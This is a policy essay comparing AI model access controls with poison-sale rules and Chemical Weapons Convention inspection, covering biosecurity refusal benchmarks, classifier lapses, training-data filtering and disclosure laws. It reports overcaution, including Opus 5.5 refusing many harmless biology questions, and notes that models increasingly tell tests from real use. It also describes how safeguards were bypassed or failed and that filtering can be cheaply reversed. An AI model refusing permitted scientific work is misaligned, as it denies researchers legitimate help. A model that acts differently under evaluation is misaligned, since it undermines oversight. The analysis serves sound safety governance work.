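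This disagreement cannot be interpreted with only three raters. The third chemist may have worked on a harder problem, asked less effective questions or had higher standards. Averaging the ratings would wrongly suggest that the model is moderately useful in chemistry, which none of the three thought. The two high ratings were above the biology median, so they do not support the idea that chemistry can safely be treated as the lesser half of the category.

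Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented the literature and gave badly calibrated technical advice. Those weaknesses would probably hinder a chemist using the model too. But Anthropic's final reasoning refers only to new biological weapons, even though the threshold also covers chemical ones.

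Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) each have a separate section on chemical risk. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the April card, two experts in chemical defence found the model useful but incapable of new insights, much as the biologists had. The September card instead reports the chemistry ratings alongside the biology ones.

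In November, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. He quotes research exercises in which graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Results like these show steady improvement in general research help, but are difficult to turn into a separate estimate for chemical weapons.

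Other companies also combine the categories. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an article in an open-source intelligence newsletter, reports that OpenAI treats biological and chemical capability as one category and uses biological evaluations to judge whether its thresholds have been reached. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single capability level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

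Safeguards can follow the same grouping. In August 2026, Anthropic changed its biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 so that they blocked about 85% fewer requests. The safeguards still barred dual-use work in toxicology as well as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A toxicologist studying a non-contagious poison may therefore face restrictions under a biology label that people mostly associate with pandemics.

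### Should companies test chemistry separately?

Testing models for biological risks before chemical ones makes sense if the aim is to prevent the largest possible loss of life. A model that raised the yearly chance of a chemical attack killing 100 people by one percentage point would add one expected death a year. If it raised the yearly chance of a pandemic killing ten million people by only one in a million, it would add ten. Specialists who can assess weapons risks are scarce, so the time they spend on chemistry may leave less for biology.

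Chemistry and biology also require some of the same skills from a model, including searching the literature, planning experiments and working out why an experiment failed. Anthropic describes designing biological sequences as an early step towards both enhanced pathogens and new toxins, so one test of this ability can give warning of more than one threat.

A combined threshold can protect against chemical threats that nobody has tested for. If a model reaches the threshold in biology first, the company adds safeguards for both fields, so the chemical safeguards are in place early. This protection fails if a model becomes dangerous in chemistry first, because biological tests might not reveal the danger.

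A model that is excellent at virology may be weak on purifying a chemical or producing it in larger amounts, and the reverse is equally possible. Danzig's study of Aum Shinrikyo found that trained chemists could work from recipes more easily than biologists could, which would make written advice more useful in chemistry. The Amazon and Nemesys trial found large differences between domains. *Mind the Chemical Gap* argues that biology is a poor substitute for chemistry because chemical weapons have different precursors, supply chains and signs of production.

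The order matters less for the most capable models that already have CB-1 safeguards than for smaller and open-weight models, which might be weak in biology but useful in chemistry. It also matters for deciding when to relax a safeguard. A company that wants to let toxicologists do more with its model needs evidence about poisons, which a virology score can't provide. Separate tests might therefore lead to lighter restrictions in some areas and tighter ones in others.

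Another reason to test chemistry is that more than four in five past attacks used a chemical agent, so the first serious AI-assisted attack may well be chemical. Researchers could also compare their forecasts of chemical attacks with real incidents, which is much harder for an event that has never happened.

Existing chemical benchmarks don't fill the gap. *Mind the Chemical Gap* describes several, including one with more than 30,000 prompts, that test a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, its reasoning, or whether it refuses. The article calls instead for tests of whether AI can help analysts detect a secret weapons programme from public records. Such tests would be useful to inspectors but would not show a company whether its model helps attackers. The author has only low to moderate confidence that such a benchmark would improve results for defenders.

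Biology has the larger worst case, which justifies spending more on it but not inferring chemical risk from biological scores. Anthropic already uses an organic chemistry benchmark to measure its models' general scientific ability, so automated testing in chemistry is possible. A company would learn much more by using more than three expert raters and running laboratory trials with beginners, as in biology, at a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

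### Which threats resemble poisonings

"Chem-bio" is a convenient name for a team or a policy because the two fields share many people and tools. But for judging how much harm a failure could do, it is more useful to group threats by whether they are contagious than by scientific discipline.

| Threat | What limits the harm | Is the history of poisoning a fair guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of chosen victims with a chemical or toxin | The dose and the number of people who receive it | Yes |
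| Local attack on a crowd with a chemical or toxin | The amount released and how many people are nearby | Mostly, with allowance for rare large attacks |
| Chemical attack by a state, or sabotage of a large chemical site | The size of the stock, which may be enormous | Only partly, because attacks by small groups understate the harm |
| Release of a non-contagious pathogen such as anthrax | The amount released and how quickly patients get treatment | Partly, because attackers can grow more of it |
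| Release of a contagious pathogen with an *R* above 1 | Immunity, behaviour and the speed of the public health response | No |

The fourth premise therefore holds for toxins, targeted poisonings and most local attacks, including AI-assisted ones. A state can treat these as it treats other poisonings, by reducing their number and accepting that it won't prevent them all. Harm also remains limited when the molecule is new, because even a highly toxic molecule doesn't reproduce.

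A control that stops 90% of attempts to use a contagious agent could still leave almost all of the danger if one of the remaining attempts started a pandemic. Some tools of poison control, such as checking customers who order DNA, may be worth using anyway, but a government can't judge them by the number of attempts they stop in an ordinary year. It also needs disease surveillance that can detect an outbreak within the first few rounds of transmission.

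## Access to AI models as a controlled good

AI companies have begun to control access to their most capable models somewhat as British pharmacists control the sale of regulated poisons. They vet some users, keep records of what people ask and refuse some requests. Precursor controls work when the material is necessary, few suppliers sell it and those suppliers can recognise legitimate buyers. Access to AI models only partly meets these conditions.

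### Whether an attacker needs the model

No known chemical or biological weapon requires AI. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the 1990s, and people plotted to use ricin decades before chatbots existed. A particular person could still need a model, such as someone who has the intent and materials but would give up without an adviser. It is unclear how many such people exist. Novices using mid-2025 models did not do significantly better in the laboratory than those without them, but models have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic treats its strongest ones as having reached CB-1.

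Any one model is less necessary than AI in general, because another model may answer the same question. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 biology questions. Specialists with PhDs wrote 398 hazardous questions, which a model should refuse from the public, and 144 harmless ones, many on related subjects. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous questions. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

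The test recorded whether an answer contained what the question asked for, not whether it was correct or useful. Some of the permissive models are old or small and may answer badly. A strict company therefore withholds only what its own model can do beyond the best permissive model. That difference may be large for a new frontier model helping with difficult research, but it is close to zero for textbook chemistry.

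### How few the suppliers are

The second condition looks easier to meet. Thousands of British shops once held licences to sell poisons, while ten developers made all 52 models in the BioTIER test, and even fewer make the strongest ones.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security explains that the department has often sent exporters letters requiring a licence to deal with particular customers who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. It has used these letters mainly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. They work much like the catch-all clauses for unlisted chemicals, in that an exporter needs a licence once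 the government warns it. The Anthropic order was far broader than earlier ones because it covered foreigners everywhere and models that no export control had previously restricted.

Anthropic complied on 12 June by turning off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order was easy to apply to the supplier, but Anthropic evidently had no quick way to tell which customers it could still serve. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Nationality is a poor guide to who intends harm. Fable 5 was back in use by August, when Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards.

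An order like this would not work on an open-weight model after its release. A single company may have developed the model, but anyone who downloads it can run it and pass on copies, so there is no limit to the number of potential suppliers.

### Recognising legitimate users

Most of the models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but the strictest models answered fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of hazardous questions (96.4%) but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes were mostly on subjects close to the hazardous ones, where many virologists and biosafety officers work.

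SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, now repeats it regularly. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous questions on 29 October but answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of the harmless questions and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. SecureBio attributes the change to adjustments in the filters around the model. At least on this test, then, much of the burden on honest users had added almost no safety.

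*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's blog post, gives an example of that burden. The researcher asked several models about a laboratory method that removes human cells from patients' samples to make the microbes causing an infection easier to find. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist graded the best two answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One of those two answers cost five cents, about twice as much as the refusal. The test used only one question and one grader, but a scientist who gets such a refusal has a clear reason to switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

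Checking users' professional credentials isn't enough to prevent misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A scientific job is one of the first things that anyone vetting users would look for. The project therefore matters as much as the person, but a company usually knows the project only from the user's own description.

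### Four controls and their counterparts

Each of the main controls on poison sales has a counterpart in AI.

| Poison control | AI counterpart | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted sale | Vetted access | The company checks a user and a project before it relaxes its safeguards | The seller usually decides who qualifies, without a state licence |
| Sales register | Account records and monitoring | Software searches conversations for signs of misuse, and staff review what it finds | An account does not always identify a person |
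| Refused sale | Refusals and classifiers | The model declines, or separate software blocks the question or the answer | The user can try another model |
| Altered product | Filtered training data | The developer removes dangerous material before training the model | Someone with a copy of the model can train it further |

Anthropic first set out plans in October 2024 to relax safeguards for some partners after checking how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their project is (Anthropic 2026). By February 2026 it was manually vetting users who wanted an exemption from its filters. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it expanded access to its GPT-Rosalind model in May 2026 for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence. Marshall and colleagues sorted their questions to suit such schemes. They think that verified researchers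 should be able to get answers to 149 of the 398 hazardous questions, and that companies should refuse to answer the other 249 for almost everyone.

*Records and monitoring.* Anthropic's plans describe monitoring in stages, in which a small, cheap model scans conversations and a stronger one examines anything suspicious. The monitoring happens after the user has received an answer, so there is time for closer analysis than a live filter allows. The conversation record is much more detailed than a poison register because it contains everything the user typed. But questions, unlike poison purchases, have no quantities to add up, and a dangerous project can consist of many questions that each look harmless, so the company has to consider an account's activity as a whole.

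An AI provider also has to know who is using an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking case in which criminals used another customer's stolen access key for about three weeks, much like buying poison on someone else's licence. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate, which is a voluntary version of the duty to report suspicious chemical sales.

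*Refusals and classifiers.* Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, separate programs that read the conversation as it happens. Anthropic designed its classifiers to reassess an answer as the model writes it, so they can stop the answer partway through. When someone finds a way past the safeguards, staff retrain the classifiers to recognise that method.

A model's own refusals and the classifiers added to it can fail separately. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade DNA screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so a test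 of the finished product alone would have missed the weakness.

Safeguards also change after release. Between May and July 2026, the share of hazardous questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share for GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. An AI company can tighten or loosen its rules overnight without its customers knowing, whereas a pharmacist's duties change only when the law does. Different companies' safeguards can also fail on the same topics. One topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons, accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous questions that each of the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it.

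### Removing dangerous material before training

Filtering the training data resembles Sri Lanka's pesticide bans, which left the less toxic products on the market and did not depend on how people behaved at home. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because their users can remove outside classifiers and undo refusals but cannot recover knowledge the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They made a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of those terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In the last stage of training, a less strict filter used a second program to keep harmless documents that the stricter one would have removed. Filtering added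 less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-relevant biology, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of other abilities. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added only after training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information from a document or search tool, so filtering doesn't replace the other controls.

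Specialised models are smaller and easier to retrain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein.

| Improvement from the smallest model to the largest | All training data | Viral proteins removed |
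|---|---|---|
| Predictions about viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Predictions about other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Filtering removed almost two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins and almost none on other proteins. Most of this effect came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed hardly any change. The developers of two well-known open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have also left out viral data.

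Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a computing cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in O'Brien's language models would also cost less than $100. Ten thousand training steps is therefore a lot compared with earlier safeguards, but it costs little. Reversing the filtering also requires suitable data and experience in training models, which most beginners lack, so lack of skill is a much greater obstacle than lack of money, as it is in laboratory work.

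Filtering also makes a model less useful to vaccine researchers, who need good predictions about viruses. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model and remove that part before release. Developers can then offer the complete version to vetted users. Both filtering experiments were about biology, so they don't show how well filtering would work for chemical weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary chemistry.

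### Eleven months without a filter

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons. On 14 August 2026, it disclosed that until April 2026 these classifiers had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access with the filters off, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations for review. Outside vendors had hired and vetted the contractors, and according to Anthropic many of those vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even ...".

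This was like selling arsenic to thousands of strangers without entering the sales in the register that British law required from 1851. The comparison is inexact because a grocer who skipped the register left nothing to check later, whereas Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It searched them with another of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since the model may have missed conversations that mattered.

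The other difference is scale, since a single wrong setting removed the control for 50,000 people, while a careless grocer endangered the customers of one shop. Both sets of rules focused on the public and overlooked people on the business side. The 1851 act did not cover commercial users, and the Bradford poisonings began with a mistake within the trade.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed classifiers and the manual vetting of exempt users among the company's protections. It rated the risk of Anthropic's models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". When the report was published, the classifiers had been off for the contractors for about nine months. Anthropic has since raised the rating to "low". It thinks the lapse is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but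 says the discovery makes other unknown gaps like this one more likely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers the possibility of other gaps the right thing to worry about, and notes how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect.

A smaller incident on the same platforms supports his concern. A few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and stopped it within 90 minutes. Because Anthropic sells access instead of the model itself, it could withdraw what the contractors were using, which a chemical seller can't do after the customer has left the shop.

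### A product that anyone can copy

That advantage disappears when the model itself leaves the company. Stealing a drum of a precursor leaves an empty space in the warehouse, and the drum is enough for a limited number of attempts. Copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, leaves the original in place, and the copy doesn't run out with use. In this respect a model is more like a bacterium than a chemical, so quantity limits don't help, and a single leak could supply everyone who wants a copy.

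Protecting the weights of the strongest closed models is more important than stopping any one bad answer. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its main security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Mowshowitz complains that in August 2026 the company still used that standard and still treated attacks by states as out of scope.

Developers of open-weight models deliberately publish the weights, which lets other researchers study the models and lets people use them without depending on a few large companies. But a developer who discovers a danger later can't withdraw the copies, whereas Johnson & Johnson could recall its Tylenol. Copying also weakens data filtering. If one skilled person restores a filtered model's missing knowledge and publishes the result, people without that skill can use it too.

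Open developers vary widely in what they do about this. The best open-weight model in the BioTIER test, one of OpenAI's, refused 47.1% of the hazardous questions. Reflection, an American company, did more for its first open-weight model, Beam, released in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes safety training, tests for chemical and biological risk, and trials by outside specialists before release. Averaged over many kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are not comparable with the BioTIER results because the questions were different. They also describe Beam only as released, and users can change it.

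In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind frontier models. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues warned that open models could spread the dual-use abilities of frontier models "a few months after their release". If the earlier estimate is right, open models matched the general ability of the first models with Anthropic's biological classifiers between November 2025 and May 2026. They may not have matched those models at weapons-related tasks, which few people have measured in open models.

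### Time, inconvenience and physical checks

Access control can therefore only delay the spread of most abilities, and the value of the delay depends on what governments do in that time. The new American rules on DNA screening, for example, take full effect in October 2027. If a company restricts a new ability in December 2026 and open models take a year to catch up, the restriction lasts until the rules apply. If they take four months, it ends in April 2027, before the rules apply. Each level of ability can also be delayed only once. After an open model can give a beginner serious help with a known weapon, stricter rules on newer models will not take that help away, though they may still keep those models from helping with new weapons. Marshall and colleagues would like developers to agree on a minimum set of requests that their models refuse, which could lengthen the delay if developers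 of open models also found a way to make their safeguards last.

Scientists who meet refusals have good reason to think that access control mostly inconveniences honest people. The bede.im example fits this view, since the refusal kept nothing from anyone who could use an open model. But the recent improvement in Opus 5.5 suggests that companies can remove much of the inconvenience without giving up protection. Vetting can remove more of it for established institutions, but it will probably help students and independent researchers less, because they have fewer ways to prove what they are doing. The complaint is weakest for the newest models, which may offer help that is not available elsewhere.

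A third view is that controls should focus on the physical steps, because someone still has to obtain materials and make the weapon whichever model they consulted. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that Anthropic blocked its five troubling biology cases voluntarily, without any legal guardrails, and points to gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research. A check on a DNA order has the same effect whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or none, and physical DNA, unlike an open model, can't be copied over the internet.

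Physical checks, however, take longer to set up than restrictions on AI models, and many do not cover live pathogens or common chemicals such as chlorine. Where a contagious agent could cause unlimited harm, even a few months' delay from restricting models is worth some inconvenience to biologists, especially if governments use the time to close gaps in the physical checks. For ordinary poisons, a government would usually gain more from precursor laws and poison centres than from stricter limits on chatbots, because the chemistry is already public.

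## Inspection, disclosure and the limits of a treaty model

AI companies decide for themselves how to restrict access to their models, and the public mostly has to take their word for how well the restrictions work. Chemical companies have had to accept international inspectors since the CWC came into force in 1997. The fifth premise of the poison comparison is that outsiders can check compliance. To do that for AI, they need something they can count or examine and the authority to inspect it.

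### How inspectors check the chemical industry

The OPCW has no direct power over any company. The treaty binds states, which pass laws binding their companies and set up a national authority to collect declarations and deal with inspectors. In November 2025, 62 of the treaty's 193 members had passed only part of this legislation or none of it, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

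Inspectors check the declarations by visiting plants. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 130 were at plants that make unlisted chemicals, some of which could switch to making a weapon. Another 49 were at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. About 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to inspection, so at this rate the average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, although more sensitive sites are inspected far more often.

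The OPCW normally gives two days' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 site and five days' notice before inspecting a Schedule 3 site or a plant that makes unlisted chemicals. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They seldom take samples, and the OPCW planned only six sampling missions for 2025.

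Manufacturers worry that inspectors will see trade secrets. Inspectors can set their instruments to show only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty, which hides the rest of a company's recipe. OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the wider policy, under which states disclose enough to demonstrate compliance and the OPCW protects what they disclose.

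These protections helped win over the chemical industry. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators for years, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections. The companies wanted the public to see their business as separate from chemical warfare. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, which restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales. For most companies, an occasional inspection that their competitors also faced was a much smaller burden than losing trade.

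Compared with chemical companies, AI companies have less to gain from inspection, because no treaty shuts them out of foreign markets if their government refuses to join. The closest equivalent is the European Union's rules, which a company has to follow to sell its models there.

The CWC provides challenge inspections for suspected cheating. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state, declared or not, and that state has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

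No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did might have to reveal how it learned about the site, and it would risk a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of an inspection that found nothing. States have preferred to ask one another for explanations. In 2025, for example, Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the treaty's clarification procedure to question Sudan about alleged chemical attacks in its civil war. The OPCW's staff cannot investigate such allegations on their own initiative. As of March 2026, they had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more about Sudan.

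### What the inspectors achieved and what they missed

By July 2023, member states had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all, with the OPCW verifying the work. This is one of the great successes of disarmament. It was possible because states disclosed their stockpiles and inspectors could watch the weapons being permanently destroyed.

Syria did not fully declare its chemical weapons. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that the OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by 2014, but President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. OPCW staff kept reporting that the declaration was incomplete and identified 26 problems with it, of which 19 were still open in March 2026. They also identified the Syrian armed forces as the attackers in several chemical attacks.

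Syria's deception continued after it was detected. In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended some of Syria's membership rights, including its vote, but the violations ended only when Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW team that identifies attackers, set up in 2018, first entered Syria two months later. In January 2026 it reported on a helicopter attack that had injured 35 people in October 2016.

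Checking has been slow even with a cooperative government. In August 2025, weapons experts from the old regime told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors had to wait until the route was safe, and when they arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials reported that a local scrapyard had destroyed them. The inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

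The work has since gone better. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of undeclared weapons from the Assad era. In August they verified the destruction of 42 of these weapons, all aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the old programme.

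Inspections are also poor at finding small quantities. They gave no warning of the Novichok used in Salisbury. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that a toxin first found in a South American frog had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. The OPCW's head confirmed that the treaty covers this use, but an audit of chemical plants is unlikely to find an amount meant for one person.

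The fifth premise therefore holds well for declared stockpiles and large factories, but much less well for a government that hides its weapons or an individual with a small bottle.

### The November 2026 conference

The OPCW was running out of money when the treaty's members met in The Hague for their annual conference in late November 2026. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that a quarter of the organisation's €83 million budget was missing, largely because of unpaid US dues, and that its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that she warned operations might stop from 1 January.

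The United States owed the OPCW $17 million for 2026, about a fifth of the organisation's budget. By mid-November it had paid only about 20% of that (Stricker and Koblentz, 2026, *Iran may use chemical weapons. Why is Washington starving the OPCW?*). The remaining $13.6 million is about three-fifths of the gap that Dallafior described, so other countries must also have paid late. The OPCW's reserve fund can cover at most about five weeks of work, and it was empty by October.

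Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, thinks the OPCW has been affected by a general American scepticism about international organisations. He reproduces a letter in which Koblentz and 18 other experts quote a July warning from the OPCW's financial advisers that the organisation might have to cancel or postpone inspections. A large contributor can therefore weaken the checks on every other member by withholding funds, without leaving the treaty or breaking its ban on weapons. Any AI inspectorate that relied on a few governments for its budget would have the same weakness.

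In Ukraine, the OPCW is limited by what it has permission to check. Almost 14,000 incidents of Russian chemical use have been reported since 2022, and Russia has made allegations against Ukraine. The OPCW has sent three technical missions to Ukraine, and each time independent laboratories found the riot control agent CS in samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected at the front. Stricker and Koblentz write that the OPCW has confirmed Russia's use of such agents. The OPCW's own account is narrower, because Ukraine had asked it to identify the chemicals, not to establish who used them.

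States do not have to accept regular inspections of the riot control agents they declare, so the OPCW can't verify that the agents stay with the police. Outsiders who read AI companies' published safety reports are in much the same position, because they learn what a company says it has and intends to do but can seldom check.

The conference also heard a dispute over the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War and has to destroy. Nobody denies that these weapons exist. By the end of January 2026, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, or 86%. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports China's complaint that Japan has already missed four deadlines and may miss the next one in 2027. Inspectors can measure this delay precisely, but they depend on Japan to complete the destruction.

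### What an AI inspector would count

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) looks for lessons in the CWC, the BWC, nuclear inspections, American-Russian arms treaties and an export control arrangement. One lesson is that an AI agreement would need strong verification, which the BWC lacks. It is harder to decide what the inspectors would verify.

| What inspectors examine | For chemical weapons | For AI | Main difficulty with AI |
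|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Tonnes of agent | Copies of a model's weights | Deleting one copy does not show that no others exist |
| Production | Chemical plants | Data centres and chips | The same chips train harmless models |
| Samples | Laboratory analysis | Tests of what a model can do | The result depends on the tester's skill and on which safeguards are running |
| Records | Production and sales | Training records and logs of use | The logs contain private conversations |

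Computing power is the easiest of these to count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a companion paper by Wasil and colleagues, describes ten ways of checking for large, unauthorised training runs or data centres. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, don't need the other country's cooperation. Others rely on inspecting data centres and chip factories, or on chips that report their location. It also considers how a country might evade each method.

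These methods suit an agreement about the largest models better than one about chemical and biological weapons, because inspectors who looked only for enormous training runs would miss most specialised tools. Evo 2, one of the largest open biological models, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ at which California's law begins to apply.

The computing needed for a given ability also falls as training methods improve. If it fell to a third of its previous level every year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the Californian threshold and no less dangerous. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker, similarly argues that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Governments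 could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more developers whose models pose little risk, just as broader chemical lists cover more harmless work.

Test results are closer to what a government wants to know, but they are less stable than a chemical analysis. Two competent laboratories should agree on whether a sample contains sarin, but the help a model gives may vary from one competent tester to another. The answers can also depend on whether the classifiers are running, as in SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An inspector would therefore need access to the model with and without its safeguards, as well as the company's own results.

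AI is easier to inspect than chemistry in one respect. Only a few companies develop the most capable closed models, so a small team could examine all of them each year instead of choosing 200 sites from 5,000, as chemical inspectors do.

The lapse in Anthropic's biological classifiers shows what inspection could add to disclosure. Anthropic did not know that the classifiers were off for its contractors, so a duty to disclose would not have revealed the fault. An inspector who sampled conversations from every platform and asked to see the classifier's result for each might have found it quickly. Assad's government, unlike Anthropic, meant to deceive, but nobody could have identified either error from a declaration alone.

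Inspection would be much less effective for open-weight models, because an inspector can check what the developer tested before release but not the altered copies that people run afterwards.

### What developers must already disclose

Governments have so far regulated the disclosure of AI risks mainly through domestic and European law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

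| | Dates | Who is covered | What they must do | Who sees more than the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report critical incidents within 15 days | California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
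| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers scheduled from August 2026 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce the risk; under the code, usually involve outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office, which receives a report on each model from companies that sign the code |
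| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Companies that agree to it | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | The auditors |

The details of the accord are not yet settled. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the year-end deadline, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary and creates no inspectorate.

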